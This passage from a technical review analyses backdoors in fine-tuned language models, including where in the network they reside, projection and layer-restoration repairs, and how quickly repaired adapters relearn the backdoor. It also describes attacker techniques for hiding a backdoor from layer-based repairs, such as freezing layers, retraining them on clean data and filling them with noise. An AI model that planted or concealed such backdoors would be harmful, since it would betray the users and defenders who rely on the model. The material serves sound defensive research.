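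Early layers also change a lot in larger models. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA 3.2-3B to give the wrong label when a text contained one of several name-like triggers, such as "James Bond" or "Jim Bar". They then measured how far its weights were from those of a model fine-tuned on clean data, whereas ΔW is measured from the base model. The embedding table was furthest away, at 1.56, followed by MLP matrices from layers 0 to 6, at 1.09 to 1.14.

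These distances are weak evidence about where the backdoor is. A larger matrix has a larger distance even if each number in it has changed by the same amount. The embedding table is about 16 times the size of one MLP matrix, but its numbers moved only about a third as much on average. The early MLP matrices also differ little among themselves, and without a comparison between two clean models, we can't tell how much of the distance is ordinary variation. Such a comparison seems to matter, because even clean models scored higher in the early layers in Khilar's scan, which Khilar attributes to how much those layers move in any fine-tuning. Sivapiromrat and colleagues also conclude that poisoning changed the size of the weights more than their direction, but the cosine similarities they report are above 1, which is impossible.

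Their repair experiment is more informative. They restored some of the matrices to their values from before fine-tuning, then trained those matrices for ten epochs on the original dataset without the poison.

| Part restored and retrained | Share of parameters | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 90.29% |
| Embedding table | 12.26% | 86.61% |
| MLPs in layers 7–27 | 49.35% | 49.25% |
| MLPs in layers 0–20 | 49.35% | 34.46% |
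| MLPs in all 28 layers | 65.80% | 26.81% |
| Embedding table and all MLPs | 78.06% | 22.97% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.56% |

The model mislabels about 20% of inputs without a trigger, so the ASRs in the last two rows are close to the lowest we could expect. The embedding table had the largest distance, but repairing it had almost no effect.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude from the two middle rows that the early MLPs matter more. However, both sets include layers 7–20, so the 15-point gap measures only the effect of choosing layers 0–6 instead of layers 21–27. Repairing the MLPs in 21 of the 28 layers still left ASR 12 points higher than repairing the whole model, so the later MLPs contributed too. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of restoration, because the clean training may also have contributed to the improvement. Restoration was still important, because the model did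 not recover well when they retrained the matrices without restoring them first.

Khilar also cites *Language triggers hijack language circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), which found that a model's representation of the trigger is complete by 7.5% to 25% of the network's depth, or layers 2 to 8 in a 32-layer model. Khilar takes this as support for a shallow backdoor. But a defender may have to restore to a different depth from the one at which the model has recognised the trigger, and two of the three cumulative depths, 9 and 15, are beyond the first 25% of the layers in a 24-layer or 32-layer model.

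### Evidence for the late layers

Fu and Gao got nearly the opposite result when they limited their projection to parts of the 24-layer Qwen model. The projection deletes one direction from the adapter in each module. At full strength it removes more from some groups of layers than from others, so they also compared the groups at equal edit size, using

B′ = (I − αuuᵀ)B

with α below 1 where the full edit would be too large. They measured edit size as the norm of everything removed divided by the norm of all the B matrices, and matched every group to the 21.48% that a full projection of the attention modules removes. (The 19.02% given earlier is the resulting fall in B's norm. It is smaller than the 58.67% below because the removed part is at right angles to the rest.)

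| Part of the adapter edited | Full strength: size | ASR | Equal size: α | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60.4% | – | 60.4% |
| Layers 0–7 | 25.72% | 68.8% | 0.835 | 70.8% |
| Layers 8–15 | 32.90% | 54.2% | 0.653 | 66.7% |
| Layers 16–23 | 41.22% | 0.0% | 0.521 | 12.5% |
| All layers | 58.67% | 0.0% | 0.366 | 19.6% |
| Attention, all layers | 21.48% | 46.2% | 1.000 | 46.2% |
| MLPs, all layers | 54.60% | 0.0% | 0.393 | 30.4% |

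Editing only the last eight layers at full strength stopped the backdoor completely, and at equal size it worked better than spreading the edit over the whole network. Restoring those eight layers would remove the same direction and everything else the adapter does there, so it would probably work too, but Fu and Gao don't report testing it. The half-strength edit left a worse perplexity than the full edit to all layers (29.13 compared with 23.33).

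Editing the early layers seems to have made the backdoor worse. ASR rose from 60.4% to 70.8%, though this may not mean much by itself, because deleting random directions, which barely overlap with the adapter's output, raised it to 72.9%. Fu and Gao also report that after partial edits to the early or middle layers, the payload appeared without any trigger 66.7% of the time, up from 8.3%. Those percentages match eight and one prompts out of twelve, so the sample is tiny, but the change is large. A defender who repairs the wrong layers could end up with a model that produces the payload more often in normal use.

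Fu and Gao explain this with a bound on how far an edit can spread:

change at the last layer ≤ Σ_ℓ e_ℓ · L_(ℓ+1) · L_(ℓ+2) · … · L_last

Here e_ℓ is the change that the edit causes directly at layer ℓ, and each L is the largest factor by which a later layer can multiply the difference between two inputs. If every L were 1.1, the change from an edit at layer 0 of a 24-layer model could grow almost ninefold by the end, while the change from an edit at layer 20 could grow by only a third. On their account, early edits disturb the model's ordinary processing but leave the late layers that write the payload intact. The bound is consistent with this account but does not confirm it, because it gives only the greatest possible effect.

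Another possible explanation is that the trigger's direction is estimated less accurately in the early layers. The projection relies on an estimate for each module, so with poor estimates it would do little even if the early layers were essential to the backdoor. Zeroing the adapter in layers 0–7 would avoid this problem because it doesn't require a direction.

### Why the studies find different places

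The studies that point to early layers and the one that points to late layers don't necessarily contradict each other. A backdoor has to recognise the trigger and then produce the payload. If recognition happens early and the payload appears late, a repair can work in either the early or the late layers. NEEDLE, for example, left the first 11 layers unchanged and still stopped nearly all the attacks. Khilar tested windows of only four layers, so restoring the last eight might still have worked.

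The measurements also detect different things. Neither a large weight change nor a readable trigger shows which weights produce the payload. One of Khilar's Qwen models had lost its backdoor during further training, yet the trigger token was still the top candidate recovered from its weights. Replacing a module's output tests whether the model needs that module for anything, including ordinary language. Only a restoration test directly shows whether restoring a layer removes the backdoor, and the result still depends on which other layers the defender restores at the same time.

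How the attacker trained the model may also matter. The evidence for early layers comes mostly from models trained without LoRA, while Fu and Gao's evidence for late layers comes from a LoRA adapter. Consistent with this, *Trigger-agnostic weights-only detection of backdoored LoRA adapters* (2026), which Khilar cites, found that poisoned and clean adapters were hard to separate using early layers (scores of 0.07 and 0.27) and much easier to separate at layers 21 and 27 (0.74 to 0.79). Khilar also thinks the training method explains the difference, but the experiments differ in their payloads too. Khilar's models learn to repeat a guess already in the prompt, while Fu and Gao's learn to write a fixed command. No study seems to have installed the same backdoor with and without LoRA and compared the layers.

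The evidence is more consistent about which type of module matters. Lamparth and Reuel, Sivapiromrat and colleagues, and Fu and Gao all found that MLPs matter more than attention, though Fu and Gao found a much smaller gap when the edits were the same size.

### Attackers can choose the layers

An attacker can also choose which layers hold the backdoor. When Khilar froze layers 0–5 and trained the rest, ASR was still 100% and clean accuracy didn't change. The trace of the trigger moved to later layers, with the trigger ranking in the thousands at layers 0–4 and first at layers 6 and 8. Because the first six layers were frozen, their ΔW is zero and restoring them does nothing.

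A defender would notice that the frozen layers had not changed at all, but an attacker can hide this by training them on clean data after installing the backdoor. Khilar did this on GPT-2-medium. With enough training, the layers' weight change reached 86% of the typical size in a clean fine-tune, and ASR stayed at 98%. Restoring those layers would remove only what they learned from the clean data.

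Khilar also moved the backdoor above layer 12 and filled the first 13 layers with random noise of the same size as an ordinary weight change. ASR averaged 100% across eight models. Restoring all 13 layers would only return them to the state they were in when the attacker trained the backdoor. Two of Khilar's three cumulative resets needed fewer layers than that, so a rule based on ordinary backdoors would fail completely here.

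Other attacks use different parts of the network. Khilar reports that in tests on GPT2-XL, the BadEdit attack worked almost perfectly in the middle layers and worst in the first ten or last five. *TrojFM* (2024) changes only the embeddings of the trigger tokens, less than a millionth of Llama-3-8B's parameters, and reaches an ASR of 93.5% to 98.3%. Restoring the embedding table would remove that backdoor, but restoring every transformer layer would not.

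Restoring part of every layer therefore seems safer than restoring all of a few layers when the defender doesn't know how the attacker trained the model. Fine-mixing and channel restoration both do this within the modules they repair. They may still leave too much of a redundant backdoor, but they don't require the defender to guess which layers contain it.

### Whether the type of trigger changes the depth

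No published study appears to count the restored layers separately for word, phrase, sentence, syntactic, style and semantic triggers in language models. Fu and Gao trained adapters with several kinds of trigger, but they report a comparison of layer groups only for the adapter with the code-comment trigger. Their results for the other kinds concern how many directions to delete in each module.

It isn't clear whether syntactic triggers would require restoring more layers than rare-word triggers. They might involve deeper layers, because a rare word is recognisable from its embedding, while a sentence structure becomes recognisable only after attention has combined several words. But the base model already processes sentence structure, so fine-tuning may only have to connect an existing feature to the payload. A defender might then be able to remove the backdoor by restoring a few layers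 near that connection.

The closest evidence across trigger types comes from one sentiment task, where Tong and colleagues reused the modules chosen for a rare-word trigger on three other triggers. A separate search for each trigger had left a lower attack success rate, so the best modules differed somewhat between triggers, most clearly for synonyms, but they overlapped enough for a shared pattern to work fairly well.

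The trigger's position in the prompt may matter less than expected. Khilar trained models with "Zenith protocol" either before or after the question. After the rank-one edit to layers 0–5, average ASR was 20% with the trigger before the question and 11% with it after. There were only five models of one kind and three of the other, and results varied widely between models, so the gap is too small to show that position has an effect.

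Triggers of the same type can also behave very differently. In the models with the backdoor above layer 12, Khilar replaced the noise in the first 13 layers with the weight change from a real clean fine-tune. The backdoor's own weights stayed the same, but Khilar counts it as lost in four of the eight models. That count overstates the loss, because the average ASR across all eight was still 77%. The result depended on the trigger's wording. All four triggers were two-word phrases placed before the question, but two failed in both of their training runs and two survived in both. When Khilar replaced the noise in only six layers, none of the four models tested lost the backdoor.

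Researchers who test only one trigger of each type could therefore mistake an effect of wording for an effect of type. They would need to test several triggers per type, with the same base model, payload and training method throughout. They would also have to restore layers from both ends of the network and report clean accuracy at every step.

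## Why one direction is enough for some backdoors and not for others

A rank-8 LoRA adapter can change each module's output along at most eight independent directions. A trigger might act almost entirely along one direction, or its effect might be spread across all eight. Fu and Gao measure this with the matrix of output differences from their repair, which records how a module's output changes when extra text follows the prompt. Each squared singular value of that matrix is the energy along one direction, and the squares add up to the total energy.

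Suppose the first of eight directions holds 81% of the energy, so deleting it leaves 19%. If the energy is instead spread evenly, each direction holds 12.5%, and deleting one leaves 87.5%. The trigger's effect shrinks less than the energy does, because energy is a squared quantity. The length of the difference falls to 44% of its original value in the concentrated case (√0.19 ≈ 0.44) and to 94% in the even one (√0.875 ≈ 0.94).

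### Remaining energy and the attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't fall in proportion to the energy, because a model produces the payload only when the payload scores higher than an ordinary answer. Suppose the trigger adds 10 points to the payload's score, and a repair reduces this to 4.4 points, in line with the 44% above. The model still produces the payload if the ordinary answer starts 4 points ahead, but not if it starts 5 points ahead. The same remaining energy could therefore mean an ASR of 100% on one set of prompts and 0% on another.

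Energy, like the size of a singular component, doesn't show how much a direction contributes to the payload. A repair could delete 95% of the energy and leave the backdoor working if the payload depended on the other 5%.

Deleting one direction per module from Fu and Gao's main adapter, for Qwen2.5-0.5B, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, even though 58.3% of the length of the trigger difference remained, or about 34% of its energy (squared length). Deleting the first direction also reduced ASR to zero on their adapter with three triggers, where that direction held only 58.1% of the energy in the average module.

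### Five kinds of trigger

Fu and Gao tested the one-direction repair on five kinds of trigger, using the same small Qwen model for each. They again used polite suffixes, not the real triggers, to choose the directions. The last column of the table gives the median ratio of the second-largest to the largest singular value of B, the adapter matrix they project.

| Trigger | ASR before | One direction deleted | Six directions deleted | σ₂/σ₁ |
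|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code comment after the prompt | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.669 |
| Ordinary business phrases | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.650 |
| Clause before or inside the prompt | 83.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.711 |
| Double negation | 100.0% | 54.2% | 0.0% | 0.698 |
| Two clauses, loosely trained | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.674 |
| Two clauses, strictly trained | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.630 |

The zeros for two-part triggers are weaker evidence than they appear. The payload should appear only when the prompt has both an opening context and a closing clause. The loosely trained model saw 30 clean examples of each part on its own but still produced the payload on 91.7% of prompts with only the closing clause, so it had in effect learned another suffix trigger. The strict version, trained with 90 clean examples of each part, did not produce the payload for either part alone, but it produced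 it for only 25% of prompts with both. Fu and Gao attribute this to the small model's limited capacity to learn a strict combination. If the test used 24 prompts, which would fit the table's percentages, the repair reduced the strict version's successes from six to zero.

Fu and Gao used only five business phrases, which the model could have learned as fixed strings, so we can't learn much from them about triggers based on meaning. A topic that people can express in many ways would be a better test. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that triggers based on meaning spread their signal across the prompt, which would make them harder to remove than triggers based on particular tokens.

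Double negation is the clear case where deleting one direction fails. Fu and Gao attribute this to the trigger rewriting a whole sentence, which they say spreads its energy over several of the adapter's channels. The singular values of B give this explanation little support. A ratio between them near 1 would mean that no direction stands out, but the double-negation adapter's ratio is 0.698, close to those of the other adapters, including the 0.692 for InternLM2.5-1.8B, where deleting one direction stopped the backdoor completely. The trigger's energy could still be spread out, because the spread also depends on how the trigger moves the channels before B acts on them, but Fu and Gao don't report the spread for this adapter.

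Alternatively, the repair may have deleted the wrong direction. The direction found using the polite suffixes was close to B's largest one, with a median cosine of 0.93, but the double negation may act mainly along a different one. If so, deleting one direction could be enough if the defender chose it using sentences with double negations. Fu and Gao don't report trying this, so the 54.2% doesn't establish that the backdoor occupies several directions.

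The rank-six edit also doesn't show that removing the double-negation backdoor requires deleting six directions. That edit deletes six of the eight directions from B and six from A, the adapter's other matrix, leaving a weight change of rank two at most. On the main adapter, it reduced the norm of the weight change by about 71% and left perplexity at 24.11, close to the base model's 24.59. An edit this large removes most of what the adapter learned, so it would probably stop many backdoors, however they were spread across directions. Fu and Gao give no results for deleting two to five directions from the double-negation adapter, which would show how many deletions are needed.

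### Two payloads with one main direction

Fu and Gao also tried to make a backdoor that would need two directions. They trained one adapter so that the code comment triggers a shell command and the word "hello" triggers a paragraph of Chinese commercial phishing. Because the payloads have so little in common, one might expect each trigger to need its own direction.

The first direction held 80.76% of the energy and the second held 9.68%. Deleting only the first stopped both payloads, which had worked 75% and 100% of the time, and reduced the norm of the B matrices by 21.47%. Deleting the second as well increased the norm reduction to 32.32% with no further benefit.

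Fu and Gao propose that the first direction is a shared switch that makes the model replace its normal reply with a fixed template. They note that they measure the differences on the prompt, before the model writes any of the payload. This doesn't rule out a payload-specific direction, because a model can prepare part of its answer while processing the prompt. But a shared switch would explain why two such different payloads stop together.

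Some of the concentration arises because B amplifies its largest direction. With the main adapter's typical singular values, amplification alone would give the first direction about 2.2 times the energy of the second. In the two-payload adapter, the ratio was 8.3. The comparison is rough because the ratios come from different adapters, but it suggests that amplification isn't the whole explanation. Both triggers come at the end of the prompt, so the direction might also partly represent the presence of extra text.

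Adding the direction to the activations on ordinary prompts would test more directly whether it acts as a switch. If it does, the normal reply should break down even without a trigger. Fu and Gao report only what happens when they delete the direction. Deleting it would also stop both payloads if the payloads simply relied on the same ordinary feature.

Work on other backdoors gives the idea some support. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features transferred between backdoors that cause harmful compliance, refusal and manipulated sentiment, and the paper interprets them as a switch between modes of behaviour. Directions in the residual stream transferred only weakly, however, so a shared switch need not be a single direction.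 The features also failed to capture "inductive" backdoors, in which a model learns a broad association and applies it to inputs unlike its training triggers.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that French and German triggers affect several of the same attention heads in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence that different backdoors share parts, because two backdoors that both involve the output language are more likely to do so than one that produces a shell command and one that produces a phishing paragraph. The same head can also carry different signals along different directions, so sharing a head doesn't imply sharing a direction.

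On the small Qwen model, deleting one direction per module also worked against more complicated attacks. It stopped an adapter with five triggers and five payloads, and another whose training had periodically deleted the strongest direction, which should have pushed the backdoor into weaker ones. When Fu and Gao deleted the strongest direction more often, every 30 training steps, the backdoor never formed.

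### The failure on Spark-X2.6-4B

Spark-X2.6-4B was the only one of Fu and Gao's models on which the repair failed with the standard suffix trigger. Across 20 suffixes, the attack succeeded in 42 of 240 attempts (17.5%) before the repair and 39 of 240 (16.2%) after it. The exact trigger from training still worked every time.

Fu and Gao ruled out three possible causes:

- **A backdoor in the base model.** Setting B to zero reduced ASR to zero, so the backdoor was in the adapter.
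- **A poor estimate of the direction.** The trigger differences agreed with one another nearly as well as on the small Qwen model, with a cosine consistency of 0.869 compared with 0.928. The signal-to-noise ratio was 0.016 on both.
- **An adapter limited to the MLPs.** They trained an MLP-only adapter on the small Qwen model, and the repair reduced its ASR from 25% to zero.

Low numerical precision is also unlikely to be the cause. Fu and Gao stored Spark's weights in 4 bits, but the repair worked on four other models stored the same way.

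They then multiplied every B matrix by the same factor to see how much of the adapter they had to remove. The energy column below shows the square of that factor. The energy values are approximate because shrinking the adapter in one layer also changes the inputs to later layers.

| Scale of B | Energy left | ASR with the trained trigger | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100.0% | 1.15 |
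| 0.9 | 81% | 100.0% | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 91.7% | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25.0% | 1.37 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.0% | 1.75 |

At half strength, the backdoor had about 25% of its energy left and still worked a quarter of the time. The main Qwen adapter had more energy left after its repair, about 34%, but its attack success rate (ASR) was zero.

Fu and Gao conclude that Spark's backdoor is spread redundantly over all eight channels. The table is consistent with this, since deleting one of eight equal directions would leave 94% of the trigger's effect, and shrinking the whole adapter to 90% did not change ASR. But uniform scaling weakens every direction equally, so the test measures how much strength the backdoor can lose and gives little evidence of how many directions the backdoor uses. A strong backdoor in one direction that the repair had missed could produce the same results. Separating these explanations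 would require deleting two or more directions from the Spark adapter or examining its singular values, and Fu and Gao report neither.

The recommended fix for adapters like this one is to scale B to 0.3 or less, or to retrain on clean data. Scaling is simple, but it weakens performance on the useful task along with the backdoor, and perplexity rose by about half.

### An audit of projection in an image classifier

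Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, tested projection under conditions that were much more favourable to the defender. The model was ResNet-18, a small image network, and the data were CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The payload was to put every triggered image in one target class. Yu trained three models for each of four triggers:

- BadNets puts a small patch in the corner.
- WaNet slightly warps the image.
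- Blended mixes a pattern into the whole image.
- SIG adds a wave pattern.

In this audit, the defender has two versions of each of 5,000 training images, one with the trigger and one without. For each pair, Yu subtracts the clean image's final feature vector from the triggered one's, then takes the SVD of all the differences. Yu tries deleting between 1 and 256 directions at six strengths and keeps the setting with the lowest sum of attack success rate and lost accuracy. A real defender would rarely have the paired images, and couldn't choose the best setting without triggered examples to test on.

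Projection still failed on three of the four triggers.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after projection | Average logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.3% | 13.9% | −0.667 |
| WaNet | 99.9% | 68.3% | +0.108 |
| Blended | 100.0% | 88.8% | +0.444 |
| SIG | 100.0% | 94.1% | +0.754 |

For all four triggers, the best setting deleted a single direction completely. Deleting more directions didn't reduce ASR enough to make up for the lost accuracy. By contrast, a larger edit did stop the double-negation trigger.

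Yu considered several explanations for the differences in ASR. The direction the SVD found had a cosine of 0.93 to 0.97 with the weights the classifier uses to recognise the target class, so the SVD had not missed the relevant direction. By one measure, the trigger's effect was spread over directions about equally widely in 11 of the 12 models, so this spread couldn't account for the differences. BadNets is the only trigger confined to a small part of the image, which might explain why it was easiest to remove, but not why WaNet was easier to remove than Blended and SIG.

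Yu's own diagnosis uses the logits, the scores that the classifier gives to each class. Let m be the target class's lead over the best other class on a triggered image. Let δ_t be the amount by which projection lowers the target's score, and δ_o the amount by which it raises the best score among the other classes. The image leaves the target class when

m − (δ_t + δ_o) < 0

Suppose the target's score is 6 points above the highest other score. If projection lowers the target's score by 4 and raises the highest other score by 1, the target still leads by 1 and the backdoor still works. Projection can therefore completely remove the right direction without changing the answer.

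This gap is the target class's lead after projection, so it is almost guaranteed to correlate strongly with the share of triggered images that leave the target class. Yu reports a correlation of −0.982 and presents the gap as a predictor of whether projection will work. The correlation confirms that projection reduced the lead by too little for some triggers, but it doesn't explain why this happened with those triggers and not others.

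The audit also found that deleting the direction reduced average accuracy on the target class from 96.9% to 76.5%, although overall accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points. The deleted direction helped the classifier recognise real members of that class as well as triggered images. Language models have a similar problem when the payload resembles ordinary behaviour, as Kim and colleagues found with backdoors that cause refusals.

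Yu tested projection only on ResNet-18, but tested the paper's own alternative on eight networks. This method flags unusual feature vectors and replaces them with the average for the non-target classes. On ResNet-18, it reduced ASR to zero for Blended and SIG, so changing the final features can stop those backdoors, even though projection there could not. The method worked on six of the eight networks and left ASRs of 89.1% and 72.0% on the other two, where it failed to flag most triggered images.

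Yu edits the features while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. For the last layer, this is equivalent to editing the weights, because projecting a linear layer's input gives the same output as projecting its weights. A repair that projects only the classifier's weights would therefore fail in exactly the same cases. The failures are much weaker evidence about repairs to earlier layers, which can stop the trigger before its effect reaches the final features. Yu also removes everything along the direction, whereas OrthoPurify and Fu and Gao's method remove only what fine-tuning added.

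Results from vision transformers suggest that the number of edited layers matters. Karayalçin and colleagues weakened a backdoor somewhat by subtracting its direction from the activations at one layer. They almost always removed the backdoor when they deleted the direction from the weights of every layer that writes to the residual stream.

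## Whether the backdoor comes back after a repair

Most of the studies so far judge a repair by measuring the attack success rate (ASR) once, right after the edit. Fu and Gao argue that nearly every partial edit to a LoRA adapter passes this check by suppressing the backdoor without erasing it. They support this by trying to revive the backdoors in adapters they had repaired.

### The relearning test

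They merge the repaired adapter into the base model's weights, attach a new rank-8 adapter and train it on five poisoned examples. After each epoch (one pass through the five examples, so at most five weight updates), they measure ASR on 12 prompts that contain the trigger.

The same training would eventually put a backdoor into any model, so the result means little without a comparison. Fu and Gao compare the repaired model with the clean base model, trained with the same new adapter on the same five examples. If the repair erased the backdoor, the repaired model should learn it no faster than the base model does.

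They also record the loss in the first epoch, which is more sensitive than ASR. If this is the usual average per token, a loss of 2.270 means the model gives each correct payload token a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 0.399 means about 67%.

| Starting model | ASR before training | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | Loss in epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.270 |
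| Poisoned adapter with B set to zero | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.266 |
| Adapter trained only on clean data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |
| One direction per module deleted from B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.399 |
| Li and Kim's projection, directions from the SVD | 0.0% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 0.685 |
| Li and Kim's projection, directions from trigger differences | 0.0% | 91.7% | 100.0% | 0.480 |
| Fu and Gao's version of LoRA-Patch | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.235 |
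| Fu and Gao's version of NEEDLE | 58.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.080 |

After one epoch of training, the model with one direction deleted per module produced the payload on every prompt, while the clean base model never did. The zeroed adapter behaved like the base model because, with B set to zero, it had no weight change to merge. After two epochs the base model had learned the backdoor too, so only the results after the first epoch can distinguish the repaired models from a clean one.

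The simpler deletions did no better. ASR returned to between 91.7% and 100% after one epoch whether Fu and Gao removed the largest singular component, the least active channels, the channels most sensitive to the trigger or random channels. It returned to the same range when they stored the repaired B matrices in 8, 4 or 2 bits, which rounds away fine detail.

The one-direction repair also failed this test on the adapter with the Chinese phishing payload, where ASR was 100% after one epoch, compared with 25% for the base model. It failed on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and on all five kinds of trigger.

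Most of these figures come from 12 prompts and a single training run. Fu and Gao repeated the main comparison with 50 prompts and three random seeds, using the adapter with three triggers. ASR after one epoch was again 100% for the repaired model and 0% for the base, but the losses were much closer, at 1.649 and 2.266. The difference in ASR therefore seems reliable, while the 5.7-fold difference in loss is specific to one adapter.

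### What the fast return measures

The adapter trained only on clean data made the five poisoned examples harder to learn than they were for the base model, with a first-epoch loss of 3.020. This is evidence against the possibility that ordinary learning from the useful task made them easier to learn.

A low loss during fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because the model predicts each token of the payload with the correct earlier tokens in front of it. A model that can still complete the malicious command can therefore have a low loss on most of the tokens even if the trigger no longer makes it start the command. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first-epoch loss after the repair was 0.0169, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% per token. This model had an ASR of zero before the training began, so it had probably retained the command almost perfectly and lost only the tendency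 to start it.

A repaired model could retain the payload command without retaining its link to the trigger. Training the model to give the same command in response to a new trigger would help to separate the two. If it learned this as quickly as it relearned the original backdoor, much of its head start would come from having retained the command's text. Fu and Gao don't report this experiment, or one that pairs the old trigger with a new command. Retaining either the command or the link counts as suppression under the definition used here, since both make the backdoor easier to relearn, but they would need different repairs.

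### The methods behind the names in the table

The table names three methods by other researchers, and Fu and Gao's versions of two of them differ from the originals.

The clearest case is NEEDLE, which projects out a backdoor direction while protecting refusals. Fu and Gao's version leaves part of the trigger direction in place, and its attack success rate was still 58.3% when relearning started. The edit had not suppressed the backdoor, so the return to 100% doesn't show that a suppressed backdoor came back. It is unknown how quickly a model repaired with Kim and colleagues' method would relearn the backdoor.

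LoRA-Patch doesn't edit weights at all in its original form. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, start from the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, they found that this direction had moved further from the base model's in five backdoored adapters than in a clean one. Their repair adds a correction to the residual stream while the model runs:

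h′ = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the suspect model's refusal direction at right angles to b. Both have length 1. The correction applies in the last eight layers and pushes the model back towards refusing. This suits the tested backdoors, which all make the model comply with harmful requests, but it would have no obvious effect on a payload such as a shell command. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average ASR fell from 74–78% to 39–50%, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell by about two points.

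Huo and colleagues designed their patch to suppress the backdoor. They leave the adapter unchanged and supply the correction separately, so anyone who loads the adapter without the patch gets the whole backdoor. Fu and Gao instead tested a weight edit that deletes the trigger direction from B and strengthens the main direction of clean activity. Their result shows how quickly that edit fails, but the same test can't be applied to the original patch because it has no repaired weights.

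Li and Kim's 2026 method projects the weight change from both sides:

ΔW′ = (I − UUᵀ)ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

Two-sided projection removes chosen output directions U and chosen input directions V. Fu and Gao reproduced it with one direction on each side. When both directions come from the SVD of ΔW, the second projection has no effect, because projecting out u₁ already deletes the whole component σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ and the other components' input directions are orthogonal to v₁. The edit is the same as deleting the largest singular component of ΔW, and it leaves 55.4% of ΔW's squared norm on average. When the directions come from trigger differences, the input-side projection does remove something extra, but ASR still reached 91.7% after one epoch.

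### Why editing only B leaves a way back

Fu and Gao's Theorem 2(a) concerns someone who keeps the adapter as two separate matrices and trains it further. The repair has replaced B with B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B, so the adapter's output has no component along u. A is unchanged, so it still responds to the trigger.

Let q = Az be the adapter's internal activity on a triggered input, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the module's output. The gradient with respect to B′ is the average of βgqᵀ over the poisoned examples, where β is the adapter's fixed scaling factor. The part of that gradient along the deleted direction is

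βE[(u·g)qᵀ]

where E means the average over examples. This is zero only if u·g and q cancel out across the examples. They usually won't, because the model isn't yet producing the payload, so the loss still pushes the output along u, and q still carries the trigger signal.

Projection removes what the matrix currently writes along u, but it doesn't constrain later updates. Suppose an adapter has two channels, β is 2, and a triggered input gives q = (1, 0). If u·g = −0.5 and the step size is 0.1, one step of gradient descent changes the row of B′ that writes along u from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0). On the next triggered input, the adapter writes 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 along u, the direction the repair had deleted.

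Fu and Gao measured this gradient in all 168 modules of the small Qwen model and found that it was never zero. The deleted direction received 3.47% of the squared gradient on average. They compare this with 1/896, or 0.11%, for a random direction, but that benchmark fits only the matrices with 896 outputs. Two of the seven matrices in each layer have 128 outputs and two have 4,864, so the average share for a random direction is about 0.28%. The deleted direction therefore received about 12 times the random share, rather than the 31 times they report.

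The theorem proves only that the gradient isn't zero under its assumptions, and a new adapter with a random A would usually have a nonzero gradient in the same place. The theorem doesn't give a minimum speed for relearning or show that the poisoned A makes relearning faster than a random A would.

### Why merged weights need another explanation

This argument doesn't apply to the relearning results in the table, because they come from merged weights. Merging stores the single matrix W0 + βB′A, so the poisoned A no longer exists as a separate matrix that training could use. The new adapter starts with its own A.

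The zeroed adapter kept the poisoned A unchanged, but after merging, the model learned the backdoor at the same speed as the base model. Fu and Gao also combined the poisoned A with output directions from a clean adapter, and that model also had an ASR of 0% after one epoch, with a loss of 2.210. The fast return must therefore come from the effect that the merged product still has on the model.

That remaining weight change is β(I − uuᵀ)BA. After the one-direction repair, the trigger still moves the adapter's outputs 58.30% as much as before, which was too little to set off the payload on the test prompts. Fu and Gao propose that this remaining movement still brings the model's internal activations partway towards the payload, so the new adapter has less to learn. They prove that some of the trigger difference remains, but their claim that this speeds up learning depends on experiments.

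A defender who sets B to zero and merges the adapter gets the base model back. If the defender instead shares the adapter file, which still contains the poisoned A, the next person to train it may start with weights that already detect the trigger. Fu and Gao measured gradients for unmerged adapters but don't report how fast the backdoor returns in them.

### Removing more of the trigger difference

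To test their explanation, Fu and Gao deleted more directions in successive rounds. In each round they found a new output direction and a new input direction, made them orthogonal to the earlier ones, and removed all the directions found so far from the original B and A.

| Rounds | Trigger difference left | Norm of ΔW | ASR after 1 epoch | Loss in epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.30% | 3.455 | 100.0% | 0.424 |
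| 2 | 36.56% | 2.931 | 100.0% | 0.883 |
| 3 | 28.43% | 2.514 | 75.0% | 1.236 |
| 4 | 22.72% | 2.137 | 41.7% | 1.558 |
| 5 | 16.85% | 1.766 | 8.3% | 1.770 |
| 6 | 12.36% | 1.379 | 0.0% | 1.978 |

The backdoor returned more slowly when less of the trigger difference remained, and after six rounds it no longer came back in the first epoch. But after two epochs, ASR was 100% in every case, as it was for the base.

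Editing A as well as B made little difference here. Five rounds on B alone left 18.04% of the trigger difference, an ASR of 16.7% and a loss of 1.763. Five rounds on both matrices gave almost the same results, with an ASR of 8.3%, a difference of one prompt out of 12. This fits the account of merged weights, in which only the product of the two matrices matters. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three seeds, however, a single round on both matrices left an ASR of 48.7% after one epoch, so editing both may help on some adapters.

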